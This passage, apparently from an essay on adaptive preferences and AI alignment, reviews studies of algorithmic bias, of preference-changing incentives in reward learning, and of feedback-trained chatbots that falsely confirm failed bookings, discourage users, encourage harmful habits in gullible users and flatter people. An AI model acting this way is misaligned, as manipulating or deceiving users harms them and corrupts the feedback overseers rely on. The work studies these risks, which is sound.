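Suppose an AI divides 12 hours of a careers adviser's time between Rosa and her colleague Ana, who would in fact gain equally from the same help. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, so the AI scores each woman's benefit as w·ln(hours), where the weight w is how strongly she seems to want help. The total score is highest when a little more time would add the same amount to either woman's score. That amount is proportional to w divided by the hours she already has, so the AI allocates hours in proportion to the weights. With equal weights, each woman gets 6 hours. If adaptation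 has halved Rosa's weight, from 1 to 0.5, she gets 4 hours and Ana gets 8.

If Rosa lowers her hopes again because she gets less help, and her weight drops to 0.25, the next split is 2.4 hours for her and 9.6 for Ana. Sen suggested that something like this happens in families, where a woman who asks for little goes on getting little. The logarithm softens the effect of the difference in weights. If the AI scored benefit as w times hours, it would give all 12 hours to Ana, however small that difference was.

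A preferentist may reply that Ana does want the help more, and that giving hours to someone who doesn't want them wastes the adviser's time. That is right if Rosa thought it over, but harder to accept if she gave up, and the AI would see the same weight in either case.

Rosa could also lose hours without having adapted. If the AI assumes the same β for everybody, it will take a woman's careless answers at the end of a long shift as a sign that she doesn't much mind. If Rosa's true β is half of Ana's, the AI will halve her weight and give her 4 hours, just as if she had adapted.

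### When lower spending looked like lower need

Something close to the sharing example happened in American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. Patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and the health systems assumed that the most expensive patients had the greatest needs.

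The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. The score predicted cost fairly. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic help, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so the software ranked them as healthier than they were. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

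This is only indirect evidence about adaptation, because the software predicted spending, not preferences, and the study could not establish why Black patients spent less, though all of them had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some lacked transport or could not get away from work or children, that some distrusted the health system, and that doctors may have treated them differently. A patient who misses an appointment to keep a job is making a constrained choice, while one who has learned to expect little from doctors and no longer thinks of going is closer to Sen's widows. Either way, the software gave patients a lower score for having used less care. Black patients also had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which seems more consistent with getting care too late than with not wanting it.

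When the researchers trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined health with cost cut that difference by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Doctors using their own judgement had corrected much less of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled in the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had entered at random.

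The fix worked because hospitals had a measure of illness that did not depend on how much care patients sought. Sen similarly used survival rates to show deprivation among women who did not complain. An independent measure of whether a training course would benefit Rosa is much harder to find.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments told the insurer UnitedHealth to prove that its algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Their letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. That wording matters because the software's designers had deliberately left race out.

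In May 2024, the US health department (HHS) published a rule against discrimination in health programmes that receive its funding, and its letter on AI lists risk prediction and resource allocation among the uses that affect care. Health systems had until May 2025 to comply, but La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, describe political uncertainty about whether the government would enforce the rule. Researchers have also worked on catching bias earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could pick out the least biased of several possible prediction targets, such as cost or chronic conditions, from the records of about a thousand patients.

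### Advice that expects less of some people

An AI can also assume that people want little even if those people have never lowered their expectations. Gabriel notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face. A chatbot that knows little about the person asking has to rely on training data about other people, some of whom adapted to deprivation and some of whom held stereotypes about those who did.

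Pay is the easiest place to measure this. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbot models what opening salary a job applicant in Denver should request, changing only how the applicants described themselves. In 111 of 400 comparisons, the advice for two kinds of applicant differed significantly, and women often got substantially lower figures than men. The researchers then combined the descriptions that had drawn the highest salaries into one applicant and those that had drawn the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 tests, the models advised the "Male Asian expatriate" to request significantly more than the "Female Hispanic refugee". Because the researchers built this pair to be extreme, it shows how far the bias can add up, not what a typical user gets. Few people would give all these details in one question, but an assistant that remembers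 past conversations may already have them.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, found the same tendency in newer models and looked beyond salary. They sent 86,000 queries about job negotiations, changing only the signs of gender and not the candidates' qualifications or jobs. When only names and pronouns indicated gender, all four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

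The models also advised men and women to ask for different things. In open-ended advice, 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 per cent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men, although the prompts did not mention children or what the candidates wanted. The pattern closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of which job benefits suited a traditional breadwinner and which suited a traditional caregiver.

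The models may simply be predicting well, since advice that puts flexible hours first will please more women if women on average care more about them. Born and colleagues reply that this would still apply a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about herself. They add that workplaces and expectations about who will care for children help to produce the average, so an AI that learns it may strengthen those conditions. They also cite evidence that men and women differ less in their stated preferences for family-friendly terms when the long-term cost in pay is obvious. Some of the difference therefore seems to come from missing information, which a theory of informed preferences could correct without appealing to adaptation. An adviser that mentions childcare but not its cost in pay does not supply that information.

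Born and colleagues did not test whether users follow the advice, so its effect on careers is unknown. They also could not tell which stage of building the models introduced the difference.

In social care, an AI system may understate what someone needs. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma, released in 2024, wrote more about health problems in the summaries for men and more often played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference by gender. This is good evidence that the bias depends on the model and that developers can avoid it. Nobody allocated care from these summaries, but councils allocate it by need, and a busy social worker might read only the summary.

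Advice to school students comes closest to Rosa's case. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models act as school counsellors and answer multiple-choice questions about students with labels such as "low-income" or "affluent". When the models had little other information about the students, low-income students scored 0.59 points lower on planning for life after school than a student with no label, and affluent students scored 0.39 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4.

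But the models did not simply copy human prejudice. They recommended college more strongly for African American girls than for the unlabelled student, and when a description portrayed a student as disengaged, they rated nearly every labelled group higher than the unlabelled student. Of the 756 comparisons, 645 showed no significant difference.

A pessimistic forecast about low-income students might be accurate, as Burchardt's study of British sixteen-year-olds suggests. But a counsellor's expectation that a student will leave school is not a reason to advise her to leave, and she may take that advice as confirmation that school is not for her.

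Adamczyk and colleagues found that the average bias fell from 0.19 points when descriptions were vague to 0.07 when they included figures such as grades and attendance. For labels about social class, it fell from 0.31 with almost no information to 0.08 with average grades. This suggests that an assistant should learn about the individual instead of guessing from her group, which is good advice for most people. It would protect a cleaner who still wants to train from an assistant that assumes cleaners don't, but it would not help the Rosa who gave up, because the facts an assistant would learn about her include her lack of interest in the course.

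## What if the AI shapes the preferences it is meant to satisfy?

One of the four Rosas lost interest in the training course because an AI assistant talked her out of it. The assistant's developers may not have planned this. A system can satisfy a person's preferences by changing the world to fit them or by changing the preferences to fit the world. If developers reward it only for satisfying preferences, both methods earn the reward, and the second is sometimes much easier.

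A post called *on preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of a cooking AI that learns its goals from people's feedback. If it can easily persuade them to order toast, it can avoid baking cakes. Similarly, an AI trained to help Elster's fox fulfil a larger share of his wants could fetch him the grapes, but it would do equally well by convincing him that they were sour.

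An objective creates an influence incentive when the best way to score well on it is to change the person's preferences. The system need not intend to influence anyone, because training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, whether the score rose because the system served its users better or because their preferences changed.

### Russell's concession and Armstrong's yes-men

Russell's three principles define a beneficial machine by the preferences it realises, but he acknowledges that a machine can also shape those preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a social media algorithm that pursues clicks to go beyond adjusting to people's tastes, because it can also earn clicks by making people more predictable. He blames this on the standard model, but concedes that the "plasticity" of human preferences is an open problem for his own model too. It raises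 the practical problem of incentives to make preferences easier to satisfy, and the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change. The slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* also list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the complications that real people bring.

Russell's second principle, that the machine starts out unsure what people prefer, does not remove the problem. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask Rosa what she wants, but it doesn't settle whether to count the answer she gives today or the one she will give after a year of talking to the machine. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call any attempt to align AI with Russell's objective "futile" unless it acknowledges that AI can change what people prefer.

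Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of Franklin's who worked on AI safety at Oxford, made an early version of the argument in a post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. Suppose that "satisfy human preferences" means the AI should pursue any goal a person agrees to. The AI then does best if the person agrees to whichever goal is easiest to achieve.

Armstrong hoped to detect this by changing how many points each goal is worth. Doubling the points for one goal makes no difference if the AI can't affect what people agree to, because their agreement still decides which goal it pursues. If the AI can affect it, the change gives the AI a reason to steer people towards a different goal. So if people's final values depend on the arbitrary choice of scale, that is a sign that the AI has steered them. This test would catch an AI that turned people into what he calls engineered fanatics, each devoted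 to a particular goal. It fails if the AI turns people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because yes-men are useful to it on almost any scale, so the outcome barely changes when the points do.

### A model of a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed the most detailed mathematical treatment of the problem, and Russell was one of the group. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the AI, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, makes two changes:

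- The person can be in any of several "cognitive states", each with its own reward function.
- An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world.

A person's cognitive state is everything internal that affects how they rate things, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to them now. A change in this reward function may therefore reflect a new belief rather than a new preference. They accept this because current methods can't cleanly separate the two.

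Each reward function can score any step, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. So the model can represent what Rosa at twenty-five would think of her life at fifty, and what Rosa at fifty would think of her life at twenty-five. If some policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, because someone has to choose whose judgement counts.

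Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original outlook if the system stops. The original Bob hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100, but once converted he scores each later exposure at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him the content, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it always to show him the content, even if he later lost interest.

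A sceptic may object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, he should score the first exposure far below −100, and lower still if the system will be in use for longer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to strategic voting. If the original Bob may exaggerate to block the change, the converted Bob may exaggerate to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop. They add that summing the scores assumes that both Bobs use the same scale.

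Another of their examples shows how much depends on that assumption. A person in one cognitive state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves the person into a second state, where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. Yet over ten steps, constant inaction scores a total of 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system does best by going against what the person prefers in either state, because the second state has higher scores for both options. This resembles Sen's worry about people who get great pleasure from very little, except that here a system gets a higher score by producing such people.

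Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's but a different story. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, leaving her alone totals 20 and nudging totals 0, but over three steps, leaving her alone totals 30 and nudging totals 100. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone will think the trainer should nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no general rule based only on the scores can give the right answer in both cases. Nussbaum raised the same doubt about formal rules when she discussed the SEWA videos for poor women.

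### Eight ways to count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have when a person's reward function may change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | The system converts him | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | The system converts him, even with only one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
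| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | The system leaves him alone, or keeps him converted if he began that way | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The system leaves him alone | It gives up on helping people do better than they would have done alone, and can still push them somewhere they dislike |
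| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | The system leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The system leaves him alone, but carries on if he is already converted | Clickbait, and poor performance on long tasks |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that designers pick as correct | It depends on their pick | Someone has to justify the pick |
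| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | The system leaves him alone | A single objection can block all help |

The last objective requires a policy to be both unambiguously desirable and Pareto efficient. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every one of the person's possible reward functions rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among such policies, the AI picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other policy is better by one reward function without being worse by another. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

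Initial reward can lead to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which a system holds a person to the preferences it first learned. A system that answers only to those preferences may seem to have no reason to manipulate the person, but it can have one if the preferences would otherwise change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and he later drifts back to his old outlook, the best policy under initial reward is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimises those first preferences may encourage the patterns even if he would soon have come to question them. Learning a person's preferences again every few months may not help, because someone who is locked in will express the same preferences the next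 time.

Optimizing for a person's initial reward function can also change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he knows it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to pursue it. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and every further step has a reward of −10 under his new reward function. An assistant that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one. The problem is that he no longer wants to be a poet, so the assistant is satisfying a preference that nobody has any more. His unhappiness alone would not be an objection on a preferentist view, because satisfying a preference need not feel good. Someone who admires artistic sacrifice might still side with the younger Derek.

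Several existing training methods resemble one of these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained on the judgements of people who have read a whole answer, which resembles final reward because the answer may already have changed the reader's mind. This training can therefore favour flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward facts. If a whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues admit that these comparisons rest on idealised assumptions, for example that a system's data reveal the user's cognitive state. Real systems mix the judgements of many people at many times, and they expect this to make influence incentives harder to analyse but not weaker.

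### Long horizons and short ones

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it maximises its score. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who can switch from one reward function to another but can't switch back, in a setting where the outcome of each action is certain. They prove that if the system could earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward causes the switch.

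This is because the system loses reward once, when it changes the person, and gains reward at every later step. Diana can change back, so the theorem does not strictly cover her, but her case illustrates the mechanism. The first nudge earns 110 points less than leaving her alone, and every later nudge earns 90 more. If the gain were only 1 point a step, the trainer would need 110 further steps to make up the loss, and it would come out ahead after that.

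Limiting a system to planning one step ahead removes kinds of influence that take many steps, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user trust the recommendations less later, so a system with a one-step horizon serves clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to encourage addictive use, which takes time to set up. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where influence is worthwhile only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

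It can also be hard to tell whether a system is really short-sighted. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up making the same choices as if it had planned the whole session. A system that can't plan ahead also can't do some useful things, such as teaching a difficult subject over several months.

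*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) nevertheless argues for longer horizons. It criticizes developers for training chatbots on conversational ratings and other signs of immediate satisfaction, and it examines how this may harm people's thinking, relationships, emotional lives and sense of agency in the long run. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about systems that add up a person's own reactions as they occur, because the paper proposes replacing that score with long-term well-being. A longer horizon makes a system better at raising whatever score it has, so designers have to choose the score first. But if the new score measures something other than preference satisfaction, its designers are no longer preferentists.

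Users can sometimes resist this influence. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who is drawn to tempting content but would, on reflection, rather see something else. She can teach the algorithm this by skipping the tempting content now, though she gives up some enjoyment. This works only if she plans further ahead than a critical threshold, which differs between types of user. Otherwise, the algorithm in effect aligns her to its own objective. The result comes from a mathematical model, not observations of users, but it suggests that the people most at risk are those unlikely to plan ahead, such as a woman looking at her phone for ten minutes after a double shift.

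### What the objectives do to deprived people

The choice between earlier and later preferences matters especially for people who have adapted, or might. In the earlier cases, for example, the Rosa with the vindictive employer valued staying in her job at 4 and the course at 10, while the Rosa who gave up valued them at 6 and 3.

Suppose an assistant maximises real-time reward, and Rosa still wants the course but can't take it without punishment. She scores each week in her job at 4. If the assistant spends a week talking her out of wanting the course, she is annoyed and scores that week at −1, but she scores each later week at 6. Over three weeks, persuasion earns 11 and leaving her alone earns 12. Over four weeks, persuasion earns 17 and leaving her alone earns 16. The assistant therefore does better by producing an adaptive preference if the period lasts at least four weeks. Under final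 reward, persuasion could earn more from the first week, because the Rosa who has given up would score every week, including the ones when she wanted something better.

The assistant would score even higher, a 10, if it found her a course that her employer couldn't punish her for taking. So its incentive to change her is strongest when her circumstances are difficult or expensive to change, and that difficulty or expense is often what makes a person deprived.

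This calculation treats the 4 and the 6 as points on one scale. A system that learned only from Rosa's choices could not compare them, because choices show how much more she values one option than another but not how highly she values either. Star ratings and time spent on an app seem to allow the comparison. Developers who treat these as measures of satisfaction may count it as an improvement when a cleaner stops hoping.

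An assistant that optimises Rosa's initial preferences has no such reason to make her give up. But if she gave up before it met her, it will preserve the preferences she was left with. Suppose a friend takes the course and Rosa starts to wonder about it again. By the preferences the assistant first learned, the course is worth 3 and staying is worth 6, so it scores better if it steers her back to staying. Natural shifts reward uses the preferences she would have had without the assistant. If the hotel would have gone on refusing her, those are the preferences that the refusals produced, so this reward doesn't help.

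ParetoUD would also leave her where she is, because the Rosa who has given up rates the course below staying and can veto it. Whether it would have allowed the government programme near Mahabubnagar depends on who is right in the dispute between Baber and Nussbaum. If the women had wanted the same things all along, their earlier reward functions would probably have ranked the programme at least as high as no programme. If it gave them new values, one of those functions might have ranked it lower.

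A system can hold people back like this without any plan to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everybody has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and updates it gradually, so the model lags behind. The user trusts the assistant, which pulls her values towards that outdated model. With V for the user's values, M for the assistant's model and α for the strength of the pull, the assistant changes the user's values at each step by

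α · (M − V)

Meanwhile, experience pulls her values towards whatever suits her present circumstances, and friends and chance also affect them. Suppose that new circumstances favour a value of 1 and the assistant's model stays fixed at 0. If experience and the assistant pull equally hard and nothing else acts on her, her value settles at 0.5. If the assistant's model keeps updating, she eventually reaches 1, but more slowly than she would have alone.

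Tomašev and colleagues conclude that developers should let alignment adapt over time, because assistants that hold too firmly to what they have learned risk locking values in. They also describe "trust traps", in which a user relies on an assistant because it agrees with her, even though both have lost touch with the world. These results follow from assumptions built into the simulation, above all that a well-aligned assistant pulls its user towards its picture of her. The simulation shows what would happen if those assumptions held, and the researchers intend it as a way to find risks for closer study.

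An AI can also change a person's preferences by describing them wrongly. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's survey answers and showed them the altered version. The participants often shifted their views to match. If an assistant wrongly infers from other cleaners that Rosa doesn't care about training, and tells her so, she may come to agree.

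Recommender systems can have a similar effect by repetition. They show popular items more often, which makes those items more popular still, and people tend to like what they see often. Ashton and Franklin note that users then become more alike and more predictable, which benefits the platform even if nobody intended it. The effect is larger when a platform has more "performative power", Hardt and colleagues' term for a firm's ability to change a population of users through its algorithm. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* uses the idea to explain how firms can profit by steering people.

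An AI system can satisfy its users by serving the preferences they already have or by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and the two look the same from the outside. Ashton and Franklin conclude that nobody can tell which has happened once a system keeps learning from its users. That may be too strong, since researchers could compare users with similar people who never used the system, but they couldn't tell from the system's own satisfaction scores.

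An AI that shapes people's preferences undermines economists' use of choices as evidence of welfare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) states that if an AI can change how strongly people want things, or what they think is feasible, their purchases and engagement don't independently show that they are better off. The more influence a system has, the more it should have to meet other standards, such as having reversible effects, winning people's approval on reflection and doing well on separate measures of well-being.

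### Teaching changes people too

A critic can object that this proves too much, since teachers, friends and novels also change what people want, and few of us would want to do without them. An AI that must never affect people's preferences can't teach anybody anything.

Carroll and colleagues agree that systems are often meant to influence people, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They deliberately define influence neutrally, as any change in how a person's reward function develops compared with the AI doing nothing. But a satisfaction score does not reward a change for being good. If an assistant convinces Rosa that the course rarely leads to jobs, the assistant's score rises by the same amount whether or not the claim is true.

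The score also favours some kinds of change over others. Good teaching often leaves people harder to satisfy, at least for a while, as the programme near Mahabubnagar did. A system that maximised real-time reward would start such a programme only if it expected the new wants to be met soon enough to make up for the discontent. Teaching people to want less would not cause this discontent, so the system would not need to expect a later gain to justify it.

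So the objection shows that a ban on influence would be a mistake, and that designers need some way to tell good changes from bad ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI can follow preferences that changed because the person learned something, since the later preferences are better informed. They find it much harder to say what an AI should do when someone's values drift or are transformed by an experience, because the new values are no more rational than the old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using data on people's decisions about who should receive a kidney. Some people's moral preferences shifted over time, and whether an AI should follow the shift depends on its cause, which can't be identified from the decisions alone.

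Another approach is to ask the person. Carroll and colleagues report a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This is too permissive, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his own conversion. Pettigrew proposes that people should agree both before and after, and ParetoUD extends his condition to long series of nudges. ParetoUD protects Bob, but it also rules out changes that people can only appreciate afterwards, which may include learning to see oneself as having rights.

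Ashton and Franklin look to what people think about their own preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), one of them reports disliking mushrooms but wanting to enjoy them, and so would welcome a recommender that changed this taste. Somebody else might resent the same change. The cause of a change is therefore not enough to tell whether it was manipulation. A system also needs information about which changes the person would welcome, and by what means. They suggest that it could ask first, much as film ratings warn people about what they will see. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish to be different should not automatically override a strong preference, which would help the woman in Friedman's example who wants to stop wanting to leave the dishes.

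This answers the critic in ordinary cases. A pupil who signs up for Spanish lessons has agreed to be changed, and so has Diana if she hired the trainer when she was feeling energetic. It works less well for people who have adapted, since Rosa, having given up, may have no wish to want the course again. A system could also change people's wishes about their own preferences first and then ask for consent, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, and Armstrong's yes-men would always give it.

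## Have AI systems been seen to change what people want?

Developers who reward a system for satisfying its users also reward it for making them easier to satisfy. This is a reason to expect AI systems to change what people want, but it doesn't show that any system has done so. Researchers have looked for such changes in simulations, experiments with volunteers and records of ordinary use. They have found AI systems changing people's opinions, intentions and where they turn for advice. No study seems to have found a lasting change in what people want, though a four-week trial of friendly chatbots came fairly close.

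### What would count as evidence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation using four markers: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses on manipulation that a system learns in training without anyone planning it. The assistant that talked Rosa out of the training course can illustrate the markers.

- Incentive. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. The assistant has one if Rosa rates it more highly once she has stopped wanting the course. That alone doesn't amount to manipulation, because training may never hit on the behaviour that would earn more.
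- Intent. Here this means only that the system's behaviour makes sense as part of a plan to reach its objective. Suppose discouraging Rosa no longer improved the assistant's ratings. If the assistant then stopped discouraging her, that would point to intent.
- Covertness. Rosa doesn't know how the assistant is trying to change her. If she knew and agreed to it, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion, and if she knew and did not agree, coercion.
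- Harm. Rosa is worse off than she would have been without the influence. Some influence that people don't notice may be harmless, as when a form makes organ donation the default.

All four are hard to observe. A language model's plans, if it has any, are hidden in its internal workings. Researchers can ask people whether a system influenced them, but the question may prompt them to say yes. To judge harm, researchers must decide how a person would have changed without the system, and which changes are for the worse.

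The markers describe the influence but not what it changes. Suppose Rosa has used the assistant for a month. Her opinion has changed if she now believes that the course rarely leads to jobs. Her reliance has changed if she now asks the assistant about things she used to ask her sister. Her preference has changed if she would now turn the course down even though her beliefs about it are the same. A new belief can also change what she would choose, but if the belief is false, a theory of informed preferences can correct for it.

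To show a lasting change in preference, researchers would have to find out how people rank some options before and after using a system, compare them with similar people who didn't use it, and ask again some time after the users stop.

### Training on simulated users

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, so it is tempting to train chatbots on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. The chatbot talked with simulated users, and a language model rated its answers as those users might. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

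The simulated users talked about a harmful habit, asked about politics, wanted advice on trying something risky such as smoking, or wanted to book a trip. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political views.

The booking conversations come closest to Rosa's case. The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often told them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers then had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot turned to discouraging people from booking, and a user who no longer wants to travel has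 no reason to complain about a failed booking.

In the conversations about risky behaviour, the users were undecided about whether to go ahead. The simulation gave those who did a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot began to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers reran the conversations about harmful habits with only 2 per cent of users willing to do so. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged the gullible users' harmful habits and gave everybody else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the trained chatbot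 from the original model.

This experiment comes closest to showing all four markers at once. The ratings gave the chatbot an incentive, and its different treatment of gullible and independent users suggests something like intent. It didn't reveal the reason for its advice, which would clearly have harmed a real person. But a language model playing a traveller doesn't want to visit New York, so nobody's preferences changed. The researchers also chose how the simulated users would rate answers, so the results show what training does if a few people rate that way, but not how many people do.

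Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots trained on people's ratings got better at convincing human participants of wrong answers, which is a change in belief. Williams and colleagues also rewarded their chatbot over as many as ten steps, because in theory systems with longer horizons gain more from influencing people. They found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they attribute this to unstable training.

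### Flattery that people prefer

Real people also reward chatbots for pleasing them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models sided with that person 51 per cent of the time.

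They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of them, with 1,604 people in total, had already appeared in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper with the same title. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

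People who read flattering replies felt more in the right than those who read critical ones, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in their own. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

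If flattery makes someone unwilling to apologise who would otherwise have done so, it has changed a preference, at least for the moment. The researchers asked people straight afterwards, so the experiments don't show whether such a change lasts. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so a defender of informed preferences could say that these people had heard only one side. People often took neutral replies as approval, so the experiments had no neutral condition. The figures therefore measure the difference between the effects of flattery and criticism, not the effect of flattery alone.

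Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbots more and said they were more likely to use them again. Some were told only that the reply came from an AI, and others that it came from a person.

 

People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed their judgement just as much.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked which one they would keep talking to, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A different set of participants, asked what they valued, wanted emotional support and reassurance much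 more from people close to them than from an AI. A developer who trained only on people's choices between chatbots would miss this preference.

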